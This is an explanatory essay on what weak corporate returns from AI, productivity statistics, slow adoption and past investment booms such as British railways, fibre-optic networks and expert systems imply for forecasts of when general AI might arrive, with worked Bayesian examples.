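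That average is rough because executives chose between no effect, an effect below 5 per cent and an effect above 5 per cent, which the researchers counted as 0, 2.5 and 7.5 per cent. An executive whose firm had gained half a per cent might well have answered "no effect". A small gain is still plausible, because the executives themselves used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week. That is less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week, so even if AI doubled what they got done in those hours, their total output would rise by less than 4 per cent.

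McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026 shows the same contrast between people and companies. Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. That share was about the same as a year earlier, although more organisations were using AI widely. About 6 per cent credited AI with at least 5 per cent of operating profit and called its impact significant.

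Both McKinsey figures have weaknesses. The 37 per cent counts organisations rather than dollars, so it would stay flat even if those organisations' profits from AI tripled. The 80 per cent relies on people's judgement of their own work, which can be badly wrong. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 real tasks. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster, as the blogger Dubach recounts. Those tools are now old, and METR's later estimates are not reliable enough to show whether current tools save time, but the trial is still a good reason to doubt a survey in which people rate their own speed.

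Executives expect larger gains soon. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, and the Americans among them predicted 2.25 per cent. These panels have forecast their own firms' sales and employment well a year ahead, but AI's effects may be harder to predict. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, about twice as many respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce as reported a reduction a year later.

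### The "95 per cent" claim

The best-known figure on corporate returns is much weaker evidence than these surveys. *The GenAI Divide* (2025) claimed that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return on $30–40 billion of investment in generative AI. It was published by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops infrastructure for AI agents.

The researchers worked from January to June 2025. According to Virtualization Review (2025), they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, held 52 interviews with representatives of organisations, and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences. Fortune (2025), whose article helped make the figure famous, instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Conference audiences and publicly disclosed projects are not random samples of companies. The sample is also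 small, since 5 per cent of 52 interviews is about three.

Accounts differ on what the 95 per cent measures. In the report's summary it is the share of organisations with zero return, while in Fortune's article it is the share of pilot projects that failed to bring rapid revenue growth. A project that cut costs by a tenth would be a success only under the first definition. The underlying figures are for tools built for a specific task, and MIT NANDA counted a tool as a success only if users or executives credited it with a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. Sixty per cent of organisations had evaluated such a tool, 20 per cent had run a pilot and 5 per cent had succeeded. On those figures, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the 95 per cent had never run one.

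General chatbots did far better on the same measure, at about 40 per cent. Many employees were also using AI without telling anyone. According to a second Fortune article on the report, workers at more than 90 per cent of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40 per cent of companies had an official subscription. Whatever those workers gained would not show up as a return on an official project. The report is reasonable evidence that custom AI tools were hard to introduce in early 2025, but not that AI gave 95 per cent of companies nothing. Its research also ended in June 2025, when the coding agents that Demirer and colleagues studied were at most a few months old.

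### From tasks to the whole economy

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu published an influential estimate of what AI would add to the American economy. It uses Hulten's theorem, under which a saving in one part of an economy raises total productivity by the size of the saving multiplied by that part's share of the economy.

Acemoglu started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, and that automating 23 per cent of those would be profitable within ten years. This gives 4.6 per cent of all tasks. For the saving he used experiments with writers and customer-support staff, in which AI reduced labour costs by about 27 per cent on average. Labour is a little over half of the cost of such tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4 per cent. The result is

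0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

or 0.66 per cent over ten years. It refers to total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, and Acemoglu presents it as an upper limit.

The 27 per cent is not obviously too low now, even though AI systems have improved a great deal since those experiments. If a developer produces 180 per cent more commits but only 30 per cent more releases in the same time, each commit takes 64 per cent less labour and each release 23 per cent less. Measured by releases, then, agents in the field where AI use is most advanced save about as much labour as Acemoglu assumed for chatbots. The estimate of 1.46 by He and colleagues implies a saving of about 32 per cent.

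The share of tasks has probably changed more. Acemoglu's inputs are based on the language models of 2023, and METR's time horizons show that newer models can complete much longer pieces of work. If half of the exposed tasks were worth automating, instead of 23 per cent, the ten-year gain would be 1.4 per cent. If AI affected half of all tasks and saved 30 per cent on each, the gain would be 15 per cent, although Hulten's theorem becomes unreliable for changes that large. AGI could, by definition, do nearly all cognitive tasks. Acemoglu's low figure therefore depends on the assumption that AGI will not arrive and spread through the economy within ten years, so it cannot be used as evidence for that assumption.

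The table compares his estimate with others that Yotzov and colleagues give. Misch and colleagues applied Acemoglu's method to Europe in 2025, and the Goldman Sachs economists Briggs and Kodnani made their forecast in 2023. Labour productivity (output per worker or per hour) can rise faster than total factor productivity because workers may also get more equipment.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain | Percentage points a year |
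|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US total factor productivity | at most 0.66% over 10 years | 0.07 |
| US executives, looking back | sales per employee | about 0.25% over 3 years | 0.1 |
| Misch and colleagues | European total factor productivity | 1.1% over 5 years | 0.2 |
| US executives, looking ahead | sales per employee | 2.25% over 3 years | 0.75 |
| Briggs and Kodnani | US labour productivity | 1.5 points a year for 10 years | 1.5 |

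The small gains that American executives have already seen roughly match the pace that Acemoglu treated as a maximum. The two measures differ too much for this to refute him, but the match suggests that his figure is cautious.

### What national statistics can show

An effect of a tenth of a percentage point a year is too small to find in American productivity data, because growth varies far more than that from year to year. Output per hour in business fell in 2022, as the economy adjusted after the pandemic, and grew by more than 2 per cent in 2024. Growth picked up after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but by far more than the gains executives attribute to AI, so most of the increase must have other causes unless executives greatly underestimate AI's effect. If productivity rose by the 0.75 points a year that executives expect, the effect might be visible in several years of data.

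National statistics would also miss some real gains. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. Statisticians generally value software that a firm writes for itself at what it cost to make. If AI halves that cost, they may record less investment, even though the firm gets the same program. An employee who finishes a report an hour early and takes the hour off gains free time that appears in neither the firm's sales nor the country's output.

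It is well established that AI helps programmers produce more code and that much of the increase is lost before release. The executives' answers are weaker evidence, because "no effect" can mean that AI achieved nothing or that nobody could separate its contribution from everything else that affected sales. The answers also date from January 2026 or earlier, when firms had had the strongest coding agents for only a few months. Gains may take years to appear if firms must first reorganise. No one has yet measured how much the newest agents add to the output of a representative group of firms.

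## Do weak early returns mean that general intelligence is far off?

Firms may have gained little from AI because they are slow to change how they work, or because the systems still cannot do most of what an employee does. If firms are slow, their weak returns are almost no evidence about AGI. If the systems fall short, the weak returns show that AGI has not arrived, but forecasters still have to judge how soon developers will add the missing abilities.

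### Electric motors and the factory

The usual precedent for slow adoption is the electric motor. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David looked to the factories of a century earlier to explain why computers had done so little for American productivity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half.

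In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them, and the whole system turned even when only a few machines were in use. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then build single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But an owner with a sound steam-age building had little reason to scrap it, so many waited until they needed a new factory. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

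AI should spread faster than electric power did, because customers have less to build first. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how quickly the World Wide Web caught on once offices and homes already had computers, modems and telephone lines. Most non-physical work had moved onto computers before ChatGPT appeared, so a firm can give all its office staff an AI model within days. But the firm still has to rearrange its work, which caused the most important delay in David's account. It has to decide who checks what an AI agent produces and who answers for its mistakes.

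### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics, as the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a broadly useful technology spends heavily on retraining and new procedures. Accountants record most of this investment as a running cost, so the firm appears to be using more labour to produce the same goods. When the new procedures later raise output, no recorded investment explains the increase. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, in the shape of a J.

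Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, it takes ten of them off their normal work to redesign the business around AI. The other 90 produce $9 million of goods a year, so output per employee falls by 10 per cent. The ten are producing a new way of working, worth $1 million a year if valued at the goods they would otherwise have made, but nobody records it as output. In the third year, the ten return to their normal work, and the same 100 employees produce $11.5 million of goods.

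Part of that $1.5 million gain is a return on the $2 million the firm spent on the redesign. If such an investment has to yield 25 per cent a year, $500,000 of the gain is the required return, just as it would be if the firm had spent the money on a machine. The remaining $1 million is the true improvement.

| Output per employee, $ | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 100,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 115,000 |
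| With the redesign treated as an investment | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 |

The official figures show a slump and then a jump of 28 per cent, while better accounts would show two flat years and then a rise of 10 per cent. The distortion can be large in practice. When Brynjolfsson and his colleagues corrected American data for unrecorded investment connected with computers and software, they found that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official level.

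However, a dip does not prove that a rise will follow. If the redesign in the example had failed, the first two years would have looked the same. The surveys of executives also fit the bottom of a J-curve poorly, since most executives reported no change in productivity rather than a fall, and made little use of AI themselves. Executives would probably have noticed a fall if their firms were in the middle of a costly reorganisation, so most of the firms may not have started reorganising.

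### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expands the slow-adoption argument into a general view of AI. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but over decades. They distinguish the methods researchers invent, the products developers build from those methods, and the adoption of those products by people and firms. Methods can improve very quickly, while adoption goes only as fast as organisations, habits and laws change. Adoption is slowest where mistakes do serious harm, as in medicine. Headline figures can also hide how little people use a new tool. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research from August 2024 which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

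If they are right, firms would see weak returns at this stage whether research was advancing quickly or had stalled, so weak returns are little evidence of how fast research is moving. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same delays to apply to much more capable systems, which firms would still have to test and learn to trust, so the argument doesn't support predictions that AGI will soon transform the economy.

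Their argument is most convincing for AI that people have to fit into an organisation. It is less convincing for a system that does nearly all cognitive work as well as a skilled human, because such a system, unlike an electric motor in a factory, could do much of the redesigning itself.

### The worker that any firm would hire

Some people explain the limited use of AI outside coding by saying that technology always takes time to spread. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called this "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He argued that companies hire people all the time, although they can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. In his view, an AI worker with human abilities would be easier to take on, because it could read a firm's files and messages within minutes, and a firm that was happy with one copy could start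 another without risking a bad hire. Patel also borrowed a comparison from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, that skilled immigrants fit into an economy without waiting decades for it to reorganise.

Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel reasoned that firms would pay trillions for AI that could replace those workers. Firms paid far less, and he concluded that the models lacked the necessary abilities. He exaggerated the gap by putting AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below wages. If wages are $20 trillion, that implies revenue of $2 billion, and Anthropic alone had a run rate several times higher by the end of 2025. In September 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh used a figure of $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Wages would be about 200 times that, which is still more than enough of a gap to support Patel's argument.

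He thought the main missing ability was learning on the job, which researchers call continual learning. A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. Developers adjust the weights in training, then fix them before release. A user can correct the model during a conversation, but the correction doesn't change the weights. Teaching the model something new later is hard because new adjustments to the weights overwrite what it already knew. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, for more than 35 years, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

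*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) describes how Patel ran into this himself while spending over a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast. He rated the results five out of ten and kept a human on the job. When he worked on an essay with a model, it would start making good suggestions after he had rewritten a few paragraphs, then lose what it had learned about his style when the session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. He thought that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

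Patel also cited AI companies' spending on practice environments, which they paid suppliers to build so that models could learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that a system about to learn like a person would not need this, since people pick up new software as they go. The inference is not very strong, because teaching a skill once and copying it to every user is cheaper than having each copy learn it separately. A company might therefore do this even if it expected continual learning soon. Patel granted that this made sense for common tools, but replied that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one workplace. A biologist had told him that part of her work was judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel's point was that no laboratory would find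 it worthwhile to train a model for its own way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task.

### Replies to Patel

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) that a tool can be easy to install and still spread slowly, because people have to discover that it is worth trying. He predicted that if developers never released another model, firms with ten years to adapt would automate most of the digital tasks in white-collar work using existing systems. If slow adoption were only an excuse, firms would already be getting most of what they could from those systems. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the more modest reply in the interview itself that companies still have to be persuaded and that their purchasing procedures take time even when they hurry.

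Patel's claim about employment and Mowshowitz's claim about tasks might both turn out to be true. Firms could automate most tasks and still keep most employees if each job included a few tasks that AI could not do.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, his reply to the June 2025 essay, Mowshowitz had also questioned whether current models were so bad at learning. He argued that a model can work from far longer notes than any saxophone student, build its own tools, and retry a task from the same starting point as often as needed. He added that firms spend years training people but put almost no effort into training AI for a particular job. This is sensible while models are improving quickly, because a better model may soon make the effort worthless. Rapid progress can therefore hold returns down for a while, as buyers wait for the next version.

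Other replies in the same post accepted that AI lacked the ability but doubted that this would last. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought the limitation was the kind that lasts until someone finds a trick, as had happened with training models to reason step by step. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, noted that he and Patel roughly agreed about the next few years of progress. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032, while Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo's date was earlier because he expected research to speed up once AI could code better than people, so a discovery that seemed four years away might come within months.

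Patel has since moved to a similar position. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI that matches the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He changed his mind because AI had so quickly become able to solve well-defined problems in mathematics, and he thinks much of AI research consists of similar problems.

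His opinion of AI as an employee has hardly changed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), eleven days later, he said that models are still less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and that GPT-6 can solve a famous open problem in mathematics but cannot be his video editor. So he still believes that AI earns little because it lacks important abilities, but he no longer takes this to mean that AGI is many years away.

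### What happened with coding

Programming allows a rough test of both arguments, because coding agents improved suddenly at the end of 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" in October of that year and "alien tools" two months later, according to *what the hell happened with agi timelines in 2026* (2026). Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, reported that it had written every line of the 497 commits he contributed over 30 days. In a post quoted by *AI #149* (2026), he recalled that a year earlier Claude had struggled with simple commands and could work for only seconds or minutes at a time. Cherny is not a typical user, but many others bought the tools, and Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in the first half of 2026.

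Companies cannot have reorganised themselves in two months, but the agents had become much better, so the agents' earlier weakness must have been holding sales back. This supports Patel, who had always treated coding as the exception to his complaint. The evidence is not conclusive, because Anthropic's run rate had already grown about tenfold in each of the two preceding years, and not all of its revenue comes from programmers.

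The customers' results fit the slow-adoption argument better. Demirer and colleagues found that much of the increase in code is lost before release, because people still have to review and test it. In coding, better models raised sellers' revenue within months, but customers' gains had to wait for changes to the rest of the work. Sellers' revenue is a better guide to what AI can do than customers' profits, which depend more on how well those firms have adapted to it.

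Other work may not follow the same path as programming. Programmers can try a new tool without waiting for their whole company to change, and they can often check the result by running it. Code is also text, so an agent can leave notes in it for later sessions. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas real workplace tasks often depend on other people and have shifting goals. Colleagues may not agree afterwards on whether someone did the job well. Patel estimates that information technology is about 1 per cent of the economy and that well-defined coding is only a small part of that.

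There is some evidence that current agents fail at messy work even where people readily adopt them. In November 2026 *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay by Ramez Naam, examined data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He found that agents there could handle only much shorter tasks than benchmark results suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's agents completed at an 80 per cent success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts had implied. These employees have early access to the best models and strong reasons to use them, so slow adoption is an unlikely explanation. However, people may hand over harder and vaguer tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, which had not published figures in the same detail.

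Ordinary office work may give a clearer answer. In his February interview with Patel, Amodei said that models' scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen, had risen from about 15 per cent to between 65 and 70 per cent in a year. If agents become reliable at using computers and sales to accountants and administrators then jump, as sales to programmers did, lack of ability was the main obstacle. If reliable agents still sell slowly for years, that would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

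### How far to move a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence of this kind should change a forecast. Call AGI "near" if it arrives within five years, and let E be a piece of evidence. Then

P(near | E) = P(E | near) × P(near) / [P(E | near) × P(near) + P(E | not near) × P(not near)].

P(near) is the probability the forecaster gave to AGI being near before seeing the evidence, E, and P(E | near) is how likely that evidence would be if AGI were near. The numbers below are illustrative.

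A forecaster starts at 30 per cent. She thinks that firms would probably report weak profits from AI at this stage in either case, with a likelihood of 60 per cent if AGI is near and 80 per cent if it is not. Learning that profits are weak gives her

0.30 × 0.60 / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.18 / 0.74 = 0.24.

The fall is small because weak profits are common in both cases. She then learns that AI companies' revenue is growing very fast, which she considers 30 per cent likely if AGI is near and 10 per cent likely if it is not. Starting from the unrounded 0.243, she gets

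0.243 × 0.30 / (0.243 × 0.30 + 0.757 × 0.10) = 0.49.

Fast revenue growth shifts her estimate much more than weak profits do, even though she thought fast growth fairly unlikely in both cases. The shift depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is three to one for revenue growth and only three to four for weak profits.

Most of the dispute over early returns is about these likelihoods. A forecaster who agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor might consider weak profits 80 per cent likely whether AGI is near or far, and would keep the chance that it is near at 30 per cent after hearing about them. One who followed Patel's 2025 argument might think weak profits only 30 per cent likely if AGI were near, and would lower that chance from 30 to 14 per cent. The second forecaster assumes that AI five years short of AGI should already be making its users rich. Patel's argument supports this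 only if abilities arrive gradually and profits keep pace. If the ability to learn on the job comes late and suddenly, profits could stay weak until shortly before AGI.

The calculation that ends at 49 per cent also wrongly treats the two pieces of evidence as independent. It assumes that once she knows whether AGI is near, weak profits would not change how likely she thinks fast revenue growth is. But an AI company's revenue is its customers' expense, so a surge in spending on AI lowers customers' profits until the benefits arrive. Firms may also buy AI tools before they know how to use them, for fear of falling behind, which would produce both fast revenue growth and weak profits without any progress towards AGI.

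To allow for this, the forecaster has to estimate the chance of fast growth given weak profits. Suppose that, if AGI is not near, fast growth happens almost only when firms buy tools without gaining from them, so its chance is 12 per cent given weak profits and still 10 per cent overall. Suppose also that, if AGI is near, fast growth usually comes with strong profits because the systems are good enough to benefit their users. Its chance is then only 15 per cent given weak profits, though still 30 per cent overall. These figures put her final probability that AGI is near at 29 per cent instead of 49, almost exactly where she began.

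The connection can also work in the other direction. If AGI is near and firms are spending so much on AI that their profits suffer, the probability of fast growth given weak profits might be 40 per cent. If she left the other figure at 10 per cent, her final estimate would be 56 per cent. Nobody has the data to estimate these likelihoods, so her answer should be a range.

Revenue growth also overlaps as evidence with direct measurements of what AI can do. A forecaster who has already moved her date closer because coding agents improved should not move it again by the full amount because programmers bought them. But the two kinds of evidence can also diverge. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers an interview in which Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said that recent data were consistent with AI progress having roughly doubled in pace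 over six to twelve months. The interview also discussed why revenue growth was slowing at the same time. Because revenue also depends on prices, sales efforts and the supply of computing, the direct measurements deserve more weight when the two diverge.

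## What do earlier investment booms show about the technologies they paid for?

Investors lost a great deal of money on British railways in the 1840s and fibre-optic networks around 2000, although both technologies worked. But when governments and companies gave up on AI projects in the 1970s and 1980s, the technology had fallen short. A forecaster who sees AI shares crash would need to know whether the technology had fallen short or investors had lost money on technology that worked.

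### British railways

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway by 1843, and Parliament approved almost 10,000 more over the next five years. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, puts railway investment in the peak year, 1847, at £43.9 million, which was 7.3 per cent of GDP and more than twice military spending. Investment from 1845 to 1850 totalled £158 million, about a quarter of one year's GDP, and nearly all of it came from private investors.

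An index of railway shares fell by 64 per cent between July 1845 and October 1849, although the railways' total revenue rose every year.

| | 1845 | 1847 | 1848 | 1850 | 1856 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, £ millions | 13.1 | 43.9 | 33.1 | 13.1 | 9.0 |
| Miles in service | 2,441 | 3,945 | 5,345 | 6,621 | 8,707 |
| Revenue, £ millions | 6.1 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 12.7 | 22.0 |
| Revenue per mile, £ | 2,499 | 2,129 | 1,833 | 1,918 | 2,527 |

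Railway companies opened lines faster than traffic grew, so revenue per mile fell by more than a quarter in three years. It did not pass its 1845 level until 1856. Investment peaked two years after share prices did, because companies that had already spent heavily preferred finishing their lines to abandoning them.

Official projections put annual profits from the new railway lines at about 7 per cent of capital. Construction then cost about 50 per cent more than planned, revenue was 30 to 40 per cent lower, and running costs took half of revenue instead of 40 per cent. A line that was expected to cost £100 and earn £11.70 a year, leaving £7 of profit, would instead have cost £150 and earned about £7.60, leaving £3.80, a return of 2.5 per cent. In 1855 The Economist called the railways an honour to the country scientifically, but wrote that "commercially, they are great failures".

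Investors had a warning in 1846, when the science writer Dionysius Lardner published figures implying that the railway industry as a whole would make low profits. Many also remembered an earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, which had also collapsed. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) shows that investors in that earlier boom earned good returns in the end. Anyone who judged railways a failure after the first collapse would have been wrong about both the technology and the investment.

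### Fibre-optic networks

Telecommunications companies put roughly $500 billion into networks in the late 1990s, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*. Odlyzko estimates that long-distance fibre in the United States accounted for about $100 billion. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* suggests that fibre networks may have cost as much as $2 trillion, which is hard to reconcile with either figure. Powell (2002), then chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, gave $2 trillion as the reported loss of market value. He also counted nearly 500,000 lost jobs and more than 60 bankruptcies.

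Companies built too much because they expected internet traffic to grow far faster than it did. Traffic had increased tenfold in 1995 and again in 1996, according to AT&T researchers cited in the Los Angeles Times (2002), and many people assumed that similar growth would continue. Traffic soon went back to doubling about once a year, which multiplies it by eight over three years. A popular claim at the time was that it doubled every 100 days, which would multiply it by almost 2,000 over the same period.

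Global Crossing, one of the companies that collapsed, had forecast demand correctly. In a message to a mailing list for network operators, Odlyzko (2023) recalled that its business plan assumed demand would double every year. The company wrongly expected rivals to struggle to get cable, ships and permits. Many rivals got them, encouraged by the wilder traffic forecasts.

About 95 per cent of fibre was idle in 2001, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. A ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 calls cost $1.8 million, down from $12 million in 1999. In Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*, representatives of the fibre maker OFS Fitel disputed such figures, arguing that analysts misunderstood how carriers use their networks. Digging is expensive, so it makes sense to lay spare fibre and add the electronics later. Laser Focus World's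 *An unsolved mystery* cites an estimate that a tenth of the fibres carried traffic and used only a tenth of their channels. That is 1 per cent of potential capacity, but using the rest would have required a lot more equipment.

Demand took years to catch up with the fibre laid during the boom. Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* described carriers starting to use dormant capacity around 2006, as households signed up for broadband. Several years later, Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* reported that much of the old fibre was still unused, even though companies had installed more new fibre in 2011 than in any year since 2000. Odlyzko had the impression, though he wanted better data, that carriers never used much of the old fibre because better fibre came on the market. In some cases they ran the new fibre through empty conduits left over from the boom. The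 Business Times says that the network eventually filled up, which could be true of the routes even if not of the original fibre. Meanwhile, Woolley (2011), in *Telecom investors*, noted that Americans had gained many new ways to communicate since 2000 while paying less.

### Earlier AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. By the early 1970s, researchers had programs that could solve puzzles and answer questions about toy blocks. The methods behind these programs usually failed on realistic problems, because the number of possibilities to search grew too quickly. The mathematician James Lighthill made this criticism in a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, and British funding for AI then shrank.

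Most American federal support for AI research came from the Defense Department, chiefly its research agency DARPA, according to a history by the National Academies. DARPA paid for a five-year attempt to build programs that understood speech. In 1976 one of them, Harpy, recognised about 1,000 words, but only in sentences that followed a restricted grammar. DARPA did not fund the planned follow-up.

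The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that this period should not be called the first "AI winter", as it often is, because the research community grew steadily during the 1970s. His slides show that membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership measures interest rather than results, but the growth suggests that researchers did not lose faith in AI when some funders did.

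The collapse of the late 1980s was more serious. Haigh, again in Communications of the ACM, describes a government-funded bubble around expert systems, followed by a two-decade slump. An expert system applies rules that engineers write down after interviewing specialists. Some were useful. Digital Equipment Corporation used one to check that customers' computer orders included the right parts, and believed it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. But engineers had to write and update thousands of rules, and the programs failed in situations the rules did not cover.

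*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) studies the companies of this boom, including Symbolics, which sold expensive computers designed for Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. In 1987 the market for these machines collapsed as cheaper general-purpose computers became good enough to replace them. So ordinary competition caused part of the crash, as it did with fibre.

DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on its own programme, Strategic Computing, from 1983 to 1993, according to the ThriftBooks description of Roland and Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002). The agency promised a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. The vehicle managed only slow runs at a test site. From 1987 a new head of DARPA's computing office cut AI funding, and after about 1990 the programme merged into a wider effort to build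 supercomputers and networks. *Computer technology*, a review of the history in Issues in Science and Technology, nevertheless argues that calling the whole programme a failure is misleading.

Several of the goals were later achieved by other methods. Speech recognition based on statistical models that learned from recordings became a consumer product in the 1990s. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, about twenty years after the agency had started work on its own driverless vehicle. Neural networks, the basis of today's language models, took even longer to succeed. Researchers popularised the main method of training them in 1986, during the expert-systems boom, but their great successes came only after 2012, with much more data and faster chips.

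The crash was good evidence about expert systems and about the near future, but it gave little evidence of what neural networks would do a generation later. Someone in 1988 would have been right to conclude from it that AGI was more than twenty years away, but wrong to conclude that computers would never hold a conversation.

### How large the AI boom is

Wachter and Wachter put AI investment at 1.2 per cent of American GDP in 2025 and, based on companies' forecasts, 2.4 per cent in 2026. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 per cent. The AI figures are too high for a fair comparison because they are five companies' worldwide spending divided by American GDP alone.

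Epoch AI avoids this problem by working mostly from American statistics on computers and data-centre construction. It estimates the American share of spending on network switches at 70 per cent, which roughly matches where the big cloud companies build. Applying that share to all of the five companies' spending reduces the 2026 figure to about 1.7 per cent of GDP. Also leaving out the $155 billion a year that they spent before the boom reduces it to 1.3 per cent. The telecommunications figure probably includes ordinary telephone investment, so 1.7 per cent is the better comparison. By that measure, AI investment in 2026 is slightly above the telecommunications peak and less than a quarter of the railway peak.

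### Where the comparison breaks down

A share of GDP does not show how quickly investors must earn their money back. The Business Times says that an AI chip may stay productive for only two to five years, while railway track and fibre lasted for decades. Track that cost £100 and lasted 40 years would lose £2.50 of value a year, while a $100 chip that lasts four years would lose $25. If demand arrives ten years late, the buildings and power connections may still be useful, but the chips will need replacing. Investors who bought bankrupt fibre networks cheaply could wait for demand, but that would not work with old chips. Researchers would, however, keep what they had learned from using them.

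AI capacity also appears to be much busier than fibre was in 2001. Microsoft's Satya Nadella warned in November 2025 that his company might have chips it could not plug in, at a time when power and buildings were scarce. Chips left idle for lack of power or space are not a sign of weak demand. But reliable figures on data centre use are hard to find, and Nvidia has agreed to buy computing capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave cannot sell, which matters only if CoreWeave might run short of customers. Even heavy use wouldn't guarantee a profit, as railway shareholders were being ruined while passenger numbers rose every year.

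The most important difference for a forecast is that railways and fibre already worked when investors paid for them. Language models also do useful work, and spending on today's products is a bet on demand, as railway investment was. But nobody has built AGI. Human intelligence shows that general intelligence is possible, but not that current methods can produce it, so spending in the hope of AGI is more like Strategic Computing.

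People are also more likely to remember booms in technologies that succeeded, such as railways and the internet, because technologies that never worked leave little behind. These cases therefore can't show how often a technology succeeds after its investors lose money.

### What a crash would show

Competition could cause a crash by driving prices down while people use AI more than ever, which is roughly what happened with fibre. A crash could also happen because customers stop using systems that fail at the work they bought them for, as many did with expert systems. This second kind of crash would be much stronger evidence against AGI arriving early.

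Take the forecaster from the previous section, who gives AGI a 30 per cent chance of arriving within five years. Suppose she thinks a crash with rising use is 20 per cent likely if AGI is near and 25 per cent likely otherwise. Seeing such a crash would lower her estimate only to 26 per cent. Suppose she also thinks a crash with falling use is 5 per cent likely if AGI is near and 20 per cent likely otherwise. Seeing that kind of crash instead would lower her estimate to 10 per cent. These likelihoods are invented, but the difference between the two results doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

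Some sceptics think that any large crash should count heavily against forecasts of early AGI. They argue that the investment and the forecasts rest on the same optimism about AI's abilities, so a failure of the investment should discredit the forecasts. They also say that financial analysts rarely mention AGI and mostly value AI for modest uses, such as office software, online shopping and customer support. The sceptics think that if AI cannot earn enough even from these, it can hardly be close to doing everything else. They draw a comparison with chess, arguing that a computer that plays well may be nowhere near AGI, but that if computers could not play at all, AGI would clearly be a long way off.

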